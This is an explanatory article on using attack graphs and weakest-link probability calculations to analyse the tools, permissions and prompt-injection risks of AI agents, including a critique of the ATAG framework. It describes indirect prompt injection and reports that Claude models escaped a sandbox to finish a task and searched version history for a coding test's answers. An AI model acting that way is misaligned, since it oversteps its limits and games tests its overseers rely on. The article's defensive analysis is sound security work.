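# Attack graph analysis of the tools and devices available to AI agents

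## AI agents, their tools and the security ideas behind the analysis

Attack graph analysis is a computer security method for working out how an actor could get from a starting point to a harmful result through a series of steps. For AI agents, most of those steps involve using tools. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, and a tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending mail or switching a device on. A model without tools can only produce text, so the user has to carry out whatever it suggests. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, gives the example of a model that suggests opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email, while the user does each in turn. With tools, software carries out those steps, and the damage a mistake or an attack can do depends on what the tools can reach.

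### The agent loop

The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It registers tools, passes on the model's calls and applies permissions. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) described how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current permissions and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt for the next request includes the history of earlier requests and calls.

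To open a file or mailbox, the model writes text that names a tool and supplies the arguments. The harness can then run the call, refuse it or ask the user to approve it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a widely used tool interface, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but leaves the form of that check to the software's makers. Approval by a person is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported in May 2026 that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Most of those calls were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not measure how many harmful ones got through.

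The loop also puts web pages, customers' emails and the user's own instructions in the same prompt, and one tool's output can influence the arguments the model chooses for the next. Codex labels the items in its prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each should have. These labels affect how the model tends to respond, but they cannot stop it from acting on the wrong text.

### Kinds of tool

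*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the common tools as web browsing, running code, access to files and databases, outside services such as mail, payments and cloud accounts, and messages to other agents. Sorting them by effect helps with security analysis. Reading tools bring information into the prompt. Writing tools change something persistent, such as a document or a database record. Communication tools send information to a person, a web service or another agent.

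Code execution is harder to limit, because a command line can read, write and send anything that its account permits. Tools that operate a computer's screen raise a similar problem. OpenAI's *Plugins* includes one plugin that controls Mac applications and another that controls the Chrome browser, and either could reach services the user is already logged in to. Device tools let an agent act on physical objects. One example on the Model Context Protocol's home page is a model that creates a design in the 3D program Blender and prints it on a 3D printer.

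A tool's name does not reliably indicate its effects. A call that creates a calendar entry writes data, but it also communicates with other people if the calendar service then emails the invitees.

### How agents acquire tools

Few users write their own tools. Most connect MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an interface standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The harness requests a server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and a definition of its expected inputs. It passes these to the model, which can then pick a tool the user hasn't named. The specification's term for this is "model-controlled".

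The list can change after the user has connected the server. The specification also requires the harness to treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted, unless the server itself is trusted. A note that a tool only reads data is therefore an unverified claim by the server's author. The standard has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the standard's developer kits and over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Many of those downloads are surely automatic, so the figure is a better measure of developer activity than of the number of users.

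A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent. Under the open Agent Skills standard, it is a folder with one required text file. To save space in the prompt, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running any bundled scripts as needed. A skill therefore supplies both text that the agent treats as guidance and code that it may run. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) warned that a malicious skill could direct the agent to leak data, and advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the files of any others.

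Plugins bundle these parts. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a plugin for ChatGPT or Codex can contain skills, an MCP server or both, along with hooks, which are commands that run at set points in the agent's operation. Anthropic describes Claude Code plugins as directories of similar components that load as one unit. A user who installs a plugin may therefore add instructions, tools and automatic commands in one step. Hooks need separate review because they run without the model calling them.

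### Effective capabilities

An agent's effective capabilities are everything it can bring about through the model, its tools, its credentials and the systems they reach. If a model's only tool is a calculator, the worst result of a call is a wrong number that the user relies on, because the calculator holds no password, keeps no records and connects to nothing else.

If the same model is connected to the user's mailbox and calendar, it can arrange lunch with a colleague by finding the colleague's last message, looking for a free hour, creating the event and sending a note. It can also read years of correspondence, write to anyone in the user's name and take up other people's time. The model is no more intelligent than it was with the calculator. Some of its new powers come from the credentials, since the mail tool could not send anything with a read-only login. Others come from other systems,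 such as a calendar service that reserves a meeting room whenever an event names one. Still others exist only because the agent has both tools. To arrange the lunch, it needs the message proposing it, which is only in the mailbox, and the user's free hours, which are only in the calendar.

A permission that looks narrow can let an agent do a lot. Anthropic came to regard approving an internet domain as granting capabilities, because the agent can then use every function the domain offers. The company also considers an agent with read-only access to a database suitable for much broader use than one that can change live data.

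Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage a failure could do, given what the agent can reach. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the blast radius has grown with each new kind of access. A year before it wrote this, the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 such access was routine there.

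### Where harm can start

Anthropic sorts the risks by whether a user, the model itself or an outside attacker triggers them, and the same mailbox poses a different problem in each case.

Users can cause harm through carelessness or on purpose. A careless user who tells an agent to clear out old mail may lose records they needed if the agent has permission to delete. A confirmation step or a recycle bin can prevent much of this loss. A malicious user is harder to stop because their instructions arrive through the proper channel. The main question is then whether the agent's credentials allow more than the user's own. If an office agent can read every employee's mail, anyone allowed to give it tasks may be able to read it too.

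The model can also take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company expects more capable models to make fewer simple errors but to get better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The analysis of this kind of failure includes every tool from the start, because the model can already call all of them.

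An outsider has no login and cannot call the agent's tools, so an attack has to go through a tool that reads text from outside. A mailbox is one such tool, since anyone who knows the address can send text to it, while a calculator is of no use to an outsider. Permission to read mail therefore matters more against an outsider than against a careless user, for whom it is the least worrying permission. The agent's other tools determine what the outsider gains.

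Dehghantanha divides adversaries more finely, into unprivileged attackers, people who control content the agent reads, suppliers of compromised components, insiders, and attackers who have taken over a service the agent relies on. All five are people, so the list omits a model that goes wrong unprompted, and Anthropic's scheme is the better starting point for an agent. The finer division is still useful for analysing outsiders, because an attacker can supply a malicious plugin as a tool, without waiting for the agent to read anything. The categories can also overlap. For example, an outsider may persuade an employee to paste in a prompt, which the harness receives as an ordinary user request.

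### Five ideas from computer security

Prompt injection is text that an agent should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The text can come from the user's input (direct injection) or from a web page, document or email that the agent retrieves (indirect injection). It works because the model cannot reliably distinguish content to consider from commands to follow. Training has made successful attacks much rarer. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. The second figure is the relevant one when an outsider can send a hundred emails.

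The confused deputy is an older, similar problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial computer service. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the service's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no right to change that file. Hardy traced the fault to authority "stemming from two sources", the user and the compiler's own permission, which the compiler could not distinguish. He favoured capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a particular file and authorise its use, so that a program must show which authority it is using. An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's credentials is in the same position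 as the compiler.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It limits the damage from both accidents and attacks. But as Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) pointed out in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, an attacker who takes over a program still gets whatever privileges the program legitimately needs. For example, a mail assistant needs permission to read and send mail, so an attacker who takes it over can do both, even under strict least privilege.

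Privilege separation goes further by splitting a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the power to do serious harm. Provos and colleagues applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. An unprivileged process handles the network traffic and must ask a small privileged process, the monitor, to do anything sensitive. The monitor checks each request before acting, and it signs data with the secret key without ever handing the key over. The split limited the damage from flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that nobody knew about when it was built. This protection depends heavily on the monitor accepting few kinds of request, which is harder to arrange for an agent that is useful because it can do many different things.

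A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach. Its protection does not depend on anyone's intent. If a password never enters the sandbox, no user, model or outsider can extract it from there. Many sandboxes also include egress control, which limits where a program may send data. The usual difficulty is that a sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. The sandbox that Bolin describes in Codex applies to the agent's built-in command-line tool, while tools from MCP servers run outside it and must enforce their own limits. An analysis of a sandboxed agent therefore needs to establish which of its tools run inside the sandbox.

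### Why tool-by-tool review falls short

A reviewer can check each tool separately for bugs, excessive permissions and malicious code. These checks are useful, but they don't cover what passes between tools. The Model Context Protocol's documentation gives a harmless example from a shopping service, where one tool creates a basket and returns its number, and a second uses that number to add an item to the basket. The protocol keeps no link between the two calls, so the model passes the number from one to the other. This is a tool chain, a sequence of calls in which a later call uses what an earlier one produced or changed. The model can also pass a value between tools from two companies that don't know about each other, so neither company could have tested for it.

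The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 90 ordered pairs and fifty make 2,450, before counting longer chains. Most combinations are harmless or pointless, but a tool-by-tool review examines none of them, and the list of tools can change whenever a server updates it.

As Anthropic put it, "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data." A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a stranger's instructions into the prompt. How dangerous that is depends on the agent's other tools. The instructions can do little harm if the only other tool is a calculator, but if the agent can also read private files and send mail, the same connector becomes the first step of a possible leak.

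Hardy encountered this problem in the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. To find the fault in advance, the programmers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. For an agent, the equivalent is to examine which tools can pass data to which others, and with whose credentials. An attack graph records this information.

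## How attack graphs and weakest-link calculations work

An attack graph links conditions in a system to the steps they make possible, so analysts can use it to work out which steps to remove. Researchers developed the method in the late 1990s and early 2000s for office computer networks, where each step was usually a break-in to another machine. The logic and arithmetic are the same when the steps are an AI agent's tool calls.

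### Attack trees

The simplest version is the attack tree, which *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. The ways to achieve it, such as cutting the safe open or learning the combination, go below, and each of these is broken down into the ways to achieve it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, credits Weiss with the earlier threat tree, the first of its kind, which also starts from a feared event and breaks it down.

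An attack tree can branch in two ways. At an OR node, any one branch is enough, so a burglar who can cut the safe open doesn't need the combination. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch. To overhear the combination, for example, the burglar must be listening and the owner must say it aloud.

Once analysts have estimated the cost of each basic step, they can calculate the cost of the goal. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because an attacker can choose that one. An AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. He then supposed that the owner paid this person more, which raised the necessary bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack would then cost only $60,000, because an attacker could threaten the person for that amount instead.

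Schneier found the same pattern in PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users tended to worry about the length of their encryption keys, but an attacker could much more easily get a message from the recipient's computer than break even a shorter key.

He acknowledged that analysts can forget an attack, and advised giving the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary. He also acknowledged that the values change with time and with the attacker. For example, an analysis should include bribery and blackmail if the attackers are organised criminals, but usually not if they are bored graduate students.

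### Graphs of system states

A network intruder often returns to a machine with new privileges and continues the attack along a different path, which is hard to show in a tree. Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), therefore proposed a graph in which each node is a stage of an attack. A node records which machines the attacker has reached, with what privileges, and what the attacker has changed so far. An edge is a single action by the attacker or by an unwitting helper, such as an employee who runs an infected program.

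Phillips and Swiler's design builds the graph from three inputs. Attack templates describe general kinds of step and the conditions each one needs, a configuration file describes the particular network, and an attacker profile lists the assumed attacker's skills and equipment. The program can start at the harmful result, look for templates that end there, and work backwards through the conditions they require. Because it joins templates end to end, it can find a route that nobody had written down as a whole, which is the kind a tool-by-tool review misses. At the time, they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

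Sheyner and colleagues automated the construction of attack graphs in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. They used a model checker, a program that explores the states a formal model can reach and looks for any that break a given rule, such as that an intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine. A standard model checker stops after one violation, so they modified theirs to return every sequence of steps that leads to a violation.

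The weakness of this approach is that the number of possible states doubles with each fact added to the model. A state is a complete description of the system, so *n* yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ possible states. Sheyner and colleagues modelled two target machines and four kinds of attack step with 91 such facts, which allow more than 10²⁷ states. The intruder could reach only 101 of them, and the program finished in about five seconds. After the team added two machines, four more kinds of attack step and more flexible firewall settings, the intruder could reach 6,190 states, and building the graph took two hours.

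Much of a state graph's growth comes from repetition. Suppose an attacker can take over three unrelated machines in any order. The state graph needs eight nodes, one for each combination of compromised machines, including none. It contains six routes to controlling all three, which differ only in the order of the steps. A list of what the attacker can gain needs only three entries. With 20 unrelated machines, the state graph has over a million nodes, while the list has 20 entries.

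### Facts, rules and conclusions

MulVAL, a network analysis program described by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), works with the shorter list. It takes two kinds of input, facts and rules. Facts record the configuration, such as which programs run on a machine, which known flaws they have and which connections the firewall allows. Rules state what follows from a combination of facts. Under one rule, an attacker who can connect to a network service with a flaw exploitable from another machine can run code on the service's machine with the service's privileges. Under another, an attacker who controls one machine can connect to any machine that the firewall lets the first one contact.

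MulVAL applies its rules to the facts and adds each conclusion to those facts. Some conclusions satisfy the conditions of further rules, so MulVAL repeats the process until no rule produces anything new. The 2005 version needed only 24 rules, because the rules describe general kinds of attack and the details of each new flaw are added as facts.

Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, turned the record of this reasoning into what they called a logical attack graph. It has three kinds of node:

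- **Primitive facts** are the inputs. They are the leaves of the graph, with nothing beneath them.
- **Rule applications** are AND nodes, because a rule works only if all its conditions hold.
- **Derived facts** are OR nodes, because there may be several ways to reach the same conclusion.

In one example, an attacker wants to alter files on a file server. Two rule applications lead to the derived fact "the attacker can change these files", one for taking over the file server and one for misusing its file-sharing settings. Both require the attacker to control a web server first, so the two routes meet at a single node. In a graph for an AI agent, the primitive facts would include the agent's permissions and the connections between its tools. The ATAG framework has since adapted MulVAL for this purpose.

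A logical graph stays small because each node holds one fact about the system, while each node in a state graph holds all of them. The most demanding rule in MulVAL relates two machines, so with *N* machines it has at most roughly *N*² combinations to try. A network ten times larger can therefore take about a hundred times as many steps. When Ou and colleagues ran the earlier state-based program on 10 machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Their own program handled 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

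The saving depends on monotonicity, which Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik defined in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) as the assumption that a successful step never destroys the conditions for another step. Under this assumption, an attacker keeps every privilege gained, and the order of the steps no longer matters. Real attacks sometimes break the assumption. In a worked example from Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), one break-in also shuts down the web service it exploits. But ignoring such losses makes the attacker look stronger, so the assumption adds paths that don't work in practice and doesn't hide paths that do.

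Even a small graph can contain a very large number of paths. A graph of an attack with 20 stages and two alternatives at each stage needs only 40 steps but contains more than a million paths. Ou and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to list every path through a real network of 20 machines. Calculating on the graph itself avoids the problem, as does searching only for the easiest paths.

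The 2005 MulVAL paper describes a test on a small network with about 700 users. A scan found four known flaws on the workstations, and the analysis showed that only one gave an outsider a way in. The other three required an account on the workstation, and only trusted people had one. A list of flaws without a graph would have given the administrators no reason to treat the four differently. With the analysis, they fixed the one flaw and avoided a restart that the other repairs would have required.

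### Probabilities along and across paths

An attack path is an AND of its steps, since the attacker needs all of them. If the steps are independent, the probability that a path succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability that an attack path succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it cannot exceed the probability of the hardest step. A path with steps of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 succeeds about 8% of the time. One reliable barrier can therefore make up for several poor ones on the same path. Adding steps also lowers the probability, and a path of ten steps at 0.9 each succeeds only about 35% of the time.

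With alternative paths, by contrast, the attacker needs only one to succeed. The probability that at least one does is at least as high as that of the most likely path. Stronger barriers on the other paths cannot reduce the risk below that level, which is why a system is described as being as weak as its weakest link.

To find the most likely path, Phillips and Swiler gave each step a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Likelier steps are then shorter, and adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The standard methods for finding the shortest route on a road map can therefore find the most likely attack quickly, even on large graphs.

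In a small example that combines the rules, step A succeeds with probability 0.5. An attacker can then reach the harmful result through either step B, with probability 0.8, or step C, with probability 0.6. The path through B succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the path through C with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

Both paths go through step A, so the calculation should combine the branches after A first. Once A has succeeded, the probability that B or C works is 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92, assuming that those two steps are independent of each other. Multiplying by 0.5, the probability that A succeeds, gives 0.46. Combining the two path probabilities as if the paths were independent would give 1 − (0.60 × 0.70) = 0.58, which counts A as if the attacker had a separate chance at it on each path. The result can't be higher than 0.5, because the attacker gets past A only half the time.

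The same calculation shows what different defences would achieve:

| Change | Probability of the harmful result |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.46 |
| Close C | 0.40 |
| Halve the probability of B | 0.38 |
| Close B | 0.30 |
| Halve the probability of A | 0.23 |
| Close A | 0 |

Closing B removes the easiest path but leaves nearly two-thirds of the risk. Halving the likelihood of A reduces the risk more than closing either branch completely. A reviewer who ranked the steps by how easily they succeed would start with B and look at A last.

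### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of steps or permissions whose removal breaks every path to a given harmful result. In the example, A is a cut set by itself, and B and C together form another. B alone is not one, because the path through C remains.

An analyst can easily check whether a set of steps is a cut set by deleting those steps from the graph and looking for any remaining route from the start to the harmful result. Finding the smallest cut set is much harder. Sheyner and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every graph. One reason is that a single defence often affects many edges. For example, removing an agent's permission to send mail would close every path that ends in an email.

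In practice, a good approximation is often enough. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002) treats the defender's task as a hitting-set problem, in which each attack is a list of steps and the defender needs the smallest set that includes at least one step from every list. A greedy method repeatedly picks the best step available without considering later choices. It can miss the smallest set, but there is a proven limit on how much larger its result can be.

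Sheyner and Wing's example shows why it matters more which steps are removed than how many. Their full graph had 362 states. Removing one of the intruder's actions left 213, and removing another left 66, but the intruder could still reach the database. Their program then found a cut set in the full graph with a single member, a scan of the internal network through a misconfigured web proxy, so repairing the proxy would have blocked every path to the database.

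The smallest cut set isn't always the best one, because some steps are part of the system's job. If step A is reading incoming mail, a mail assistant can't do without it, so the defender has to look for a later step to block. Phillips and Swiler proposed giving each defence a cost that includes any loss of service, and choosing the defences that reduce risk most for the money. The MulVAL paper describes a cut that preserved the service. In a simulated attack, an outsider got from the public web server to the file server and then to the workstations. Moving the web pages onto the web server meant it no longer needed the file server, so connections from the public part of the network to the internal part could be blocked. A second run of the analysis, after both changes, found no remaining violation.

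### Sources of error

The calculation can be no more accurate than the graph, and the most serious error in a graph is a missing edge. Sheyner and colleagues proved that their graphs were exhaustive, meaning that they include every attack possible in the model, but they omit any attack that depends on something outside it. In the example above, suppose an unknown step D also leads straight to the harmful result with a probability of 0.1. Closing A would appear to eliminate the risk, but the probability of the harmful result would still be 0.1.

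Missing edges have several causes. Sheyner and Wing warned that an administrator who relies only on an external scanner can miss important attacks, because the scanner collects no data from inside the machines it examines. The rules can also be incomplete. The 2005 version of MulVAL could handle 84% of the flaws in a public list for one operating system. The rest included flaws that only leak or alter data, because the public databases didn't record which data was affected. That gap matters more for AI agents, since many of the worst outcomes for an agent with access to a mailbox are leaks.

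MulVAL's makers partly addressed the problem of unknown flaws by adding imaginary ones and checking whether they opened a path for an attacker. For a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, the software could test every possible single flaw in 12 seconds and every pair in 273 seconds. If no single flaw opens a path, the network can withstand the discovery of a new one. Ingols, Chu, Lippmann and colleagues (2009) similarly extended another attack graph program, NetSPA, to cover flaws that defenders don't yet know about and attacks through a user's own software. These methods help with unknown flaws in known programs, but they can't add a program or connection that nobody listed.

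The probabilities are often guesses. Phillips and Swiler suggested getting them from experts, incident statistics and experiments, but expected the estimates to be too inaccurate to justify looking only at the most likely path. They recommended finding all the paths that are nearly as likely and focusing on the steps that many of them share. Conclusions based on the graph's structure are more reliable than conclusions based on the probabilities. If the true values for B and C were swapped, the ranking of the two branches would reverse, but A would still be a cut set.

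Steps can also succeed or fail together. In the example, if C works only when B would have worked too, it adds nothing and the total falls from 0.46 to 0.40. If B and C tend to succeed on different occasions, the total can rise as high as 0.50. The effect along a path can be much larger. Two barriers that each stop half of all attacks let a quarter through if they are independent, but half through if both depend on the same password. Phillips and Swiler saw this problem with attacks that need access to two user accounts, since a method that works on one account often works on the other. They treated obtaining both as a single step. Bayesian networks, the other main family of models in the 2013 survey, handle the problem more generally, because they can make each step's probability depend on what has already happened.

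An agent's defences could easily share a weakness of this kind. If the same model decides whether to trust an email and later whether to send a file, text that misleads it the first time may well mislead it again. Multiplying the probabilities of the two errors would then understate the risk.

Finally, attackers choose their steps, trying the easiest route first, retreating when it fails, and learning as they go. Sheyner and colleagues allowed for some of this by calculating the result for an intruder who always makes the best choice available. They assigned detection rates, which they said were arbitrary, to four kinds of attack step and found that the intruder could reach the database unnoticed with a probability of 0.2. Adding a monitor on the database machine reduced this to 0.16. Monitoring the connection between the two target machines instead reduced it to 0.025, so that was the better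 choice. The 0.025 is apparently the chance of success by a different route, since going through the first machine would no longer help the intruder.

Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker in the example can try step A three times, with an independent 0.5 chance each time, the probability that A succeeds is 0.875, and the overall probability rises from 0.46 to about 0.81. A graph for an agent that reads strangers' mail should therefore use the success rate over many attempts.

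The same step can also be easy for one attacker and impossible for another. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (Holm and Helgeson), the Swedish Defence Research Agency compared four programs that imitate attackers, using 1,700 hours of tests. One of them, Lore, gained control of 97% of the machines on average, while another, Caldera, gained control of 7% and a third, Infection Monkey, of none. A probability of success is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind of attacker, which is why Phillips and Swiler made the attacker profile one of their inputs.

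### Testing the predictions against attackers

For many years, researchers published attack graph programs without checking whether real attackers succeeded where the graphs predicted they could. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, reported what they believed was the first such test. They tested MulVAL and found that its accuracy was poor.

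The test took place in November 2012 on networks of virtual machines that represented eight fictitious organisations. The researchers monitored 199 machines, which ran a mix of operating systems and office software. Scripts simulated employees by sending emails and browsing websites in patterns copied from real office workers. The scripts also opened every attachment and clicked every link. Two teams of security specialists from the Swedish defence research agency and armed forces had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden on the machines. They could use only publicly available tools and publicly known flaws.

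MulVAL received accurate information about the layout of the networks, along with a list of flaws from Nexpose, a commercial scanner. For each machine, Sommestad and Sandström compared its prediction of whether an attacker could gain full control with what the teams managed to do:

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines the teams took over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
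| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine if MulVAL had classed it as safe. An administrator who used the predictions to decide which machines to protect would have done better choosing at random. The program also produced 495,360 unranked attack paths for the eight networks, far too many for anyone to read.

Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 missed break-ins to two causes. All 34 involved a flaw the scanner had failed to report, many of them the same flaw in Windows. But when the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted only seven more of the break-ins. It still missed the other 27 because it assumed that an attacker who exploited a flaw from another machine would gain only an ordinary user's rights, whereas these flaws gave full control. With both problems corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40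 break-ins according to the paper's results section, or all but one according to its conclusion.

This correction offers limited reassurance because the researchers added the flaws after learning which ones the teams had used, which an administrator would not have known in advance. The researchers also tested a lower standard, under which MulVAL only had to predict that an attacker could run some code on a machine at any privilege level. With the missing flaws included, it caught all 40 break-ins but also flagged the vast majority of the machines that the teams never took over.

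Sommestad and Sandström addressed the objections they expected from defenders of attack graphs. The most persuasive is that the test really evaluated the scanner rather than the attack graph logic, which worked correctly on the facts it received. They saw little theoretical reason to doubt the logic, but replied that researchers had promoted attack graphs as practical precisely because a scanner could supply the facts automatically. An earlier study had found that scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network, and that the scanner MulVAL's makers recommended was not noticeably better than Nexpose. The objection also doesn't account for the rule about privileges, which was part of MulVAL.

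Another reply is that an attack graph shows what is possible, not what is likely, so a machine that isn't taken over within 48 hours doesn't prove the graph wrong. This is a good defence of the 74 machines that MulVAL classed as vulnerable and the teams failed to take over, because they might have taken over some of them with more time or different skills. It doesn't explain the 34 machines that were taken over after MulVAL had classed full control as impossible. Those errors are more dangerous because an administrator would have left the machines alone.

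Other objections concern the test's realism. The networks were unusually easy to attack, since some machines hadn't been updated for a decade, and two teams of Swedish specialists don't represent every kind of attacker. Sommestad and Sandström accepted both points but doubted that either explained the result. Old, well-known flaws should have been the easiest for the scanner and MulVAL to handle. The researchers also urged caution about the findings, since this was one test of one program with one scanner, and recommended further tests.

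One of the two causes of error is easier to avoid with AI agents. The harness has a list of the tools it has registered, so an analyst doesn't have to scan for them as an administrator scans for flaws. An error like the mistaken rule about privileges is harder to avoid, because the analyst still has to judge what each tool lets an attacker do, and a tool's description may be as misleading as MulVAL's assumption was.

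Sommestad and Sandström recommended expecting less of attack graphs for prediction, but still considered them useful as a framework for relating security theories to each other. Sommestad had meanwhile helped develop an attack graph program. *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) describes the program, which has built-in estimates of how well particular defences work against particular attacks. Users need to enter only their equipment and how it is connected, so the results depend less on the administrator's guesses and more on the quality of the built-in estimates.

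## Attack graphs drawn for AI agents

An attack graph for AI agents needs facts that a network scanner doesn't collect, such as which agent passes text to which and what each agent can reach outside the system. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, June 2025) adapts MulVAL to applications in which several agents divide a task. It keeps MulVAL's reasoning engine and adds new facts and rules.

### How ATAG builds a graph

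An analyst begins by describing the application as a list of facts. Some identify the agent that receives the user's request, the agent that delivers the result, and the tools each agent can run. Others record which agents pass data to each other directly, which do so through a shared store, and which exchange data with the internet or a service such as a mail server. The analyst also lists missing guardrails, such as the lack of a check on incoming text.

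For ordinary software, analysts can look up known flaws in public lists. Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one, the LLM vulnerability database. Each record describes an attack on a particular version of a model, including the kind of tool the model had, whether the tool could read or write, what the attack damaged and, where the source reported it, the success rate. In one record, an attack using a poisoned document succeeded 64% of the time against a small Llama 3 model. ATAG looks up the model behind each agent and turns the matching records into facts.

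MulVAL then applies the rules. The paper gives three rules for an attack that ends with the user receiving false information and six for one that ends with a leak by email. ATAG lists the attack paths in the resulting graph and ranks them by score.

None of the nine rules uses the facts about tools. The database records each tool's type and permissions, but ATAG passes neither to MulVAL. Tools therefore affect the graph only through an agent's links to the internet or a mail server. Giving an agent a tool for running code would not change the graph unless the analyst also recorded a new outside link.

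### The trip planner

One of the paper's two examples is a trip planner with three agents that work in sequence. The first extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. The second researches hotels, sights and restaurants on the web, and the third turns the research into an itinerary. In the harmful result, the itinerary sends the traveller to a place that an attacker chose. The graph reaches this result through three derived conclusions:

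| Agent | Conclusion | Facts required | Earlier conclusion required |
|---|---|---|---|
| City selection | An attacker can inject instructions | It takes the user's request; it runs on a certain model; the database lists a relevant weakness in that model; it has no check on incoming text | None |
| Travel research | An attacker can make it exceed its task | It receives the first agent's output; it runs on a certain model; the database lists a relevant weakness; it exchanges data with the internet | The conclusion about city selection |
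| Itinerary generation | It gives the user false information | It receives the second agent's output; it runs on a certain model; the database lists a relevant weakness; it delivers the final result | The conclusion about travel research |

The graph contains 12 facts and a single path. Only one rule supports each conclusion, so each of the 12 facts is a cut set by itself. Most of them describe things the planner needs to do its job, such as accepting requests, delivering itineraries and giving its research agent internet access. The easiest fact to change is the missing check on the text that the city selection agent receives. With a check in place, the first conclusion no longer follows, and neither do the other two.

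ATAG treats this check as either present or absent, but a real check only makes an attack less likely to succeed. In *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting each attack until it worked. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for the majority had originally been reported as near zero. Keeping the first step in the graph and giving it a lower probability would be more accurate.

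The rules also limit which repairs show up in the graph. Only the first agent's rule has a condition about guardrails, so the graph would not change if a defender added a check on the web pages that the research agent reads, or on the data it hands to the itinerary agent. Yet Gandhi and colleagues identify unchecked messages between agents as a critical weakness. The research agent's rule also applies only if an attacker has already misled the city selection agent, so no path can begin with a web page. This makes the check on user requests look more decisive than it is.

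A spelling mistake can remove an edge, because MulVAL treats two spellings of a name as two different agents. The facts printed in the paper spell the research agent's name in two ways, presumably to save space. In a real input file, that would separate the agent from its internet link, and the attack path would disappear from the graph without warning.

### How ATAG scores a path

ATAG takes the probability of each weakness from the attack success rates in its database. It scores a rule by multiplying the scores of the rule's inputs, along with the rule's own score if it has one. A conclusion takes the score of the highest-scoring rule that leads to it, and the final conclusion's score is the score of the path.

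Suppose, for illustration, the three weaknesses in the trip planner had success rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The first conclusion would score 0.8, the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the third 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Taking the highest-scoring rule leaves out the risk from alternative paths. In the earlier example with steps A, B and C, this method gives 0.40 instead of 0.46. The gap can be much larger. If an attacker has ten independent routes that each succeed 10% of the time, at least one will work about 65% of the time, but the score is still 0.1. The scores are therefore better for ranking paths than for estimating how safe an application is.

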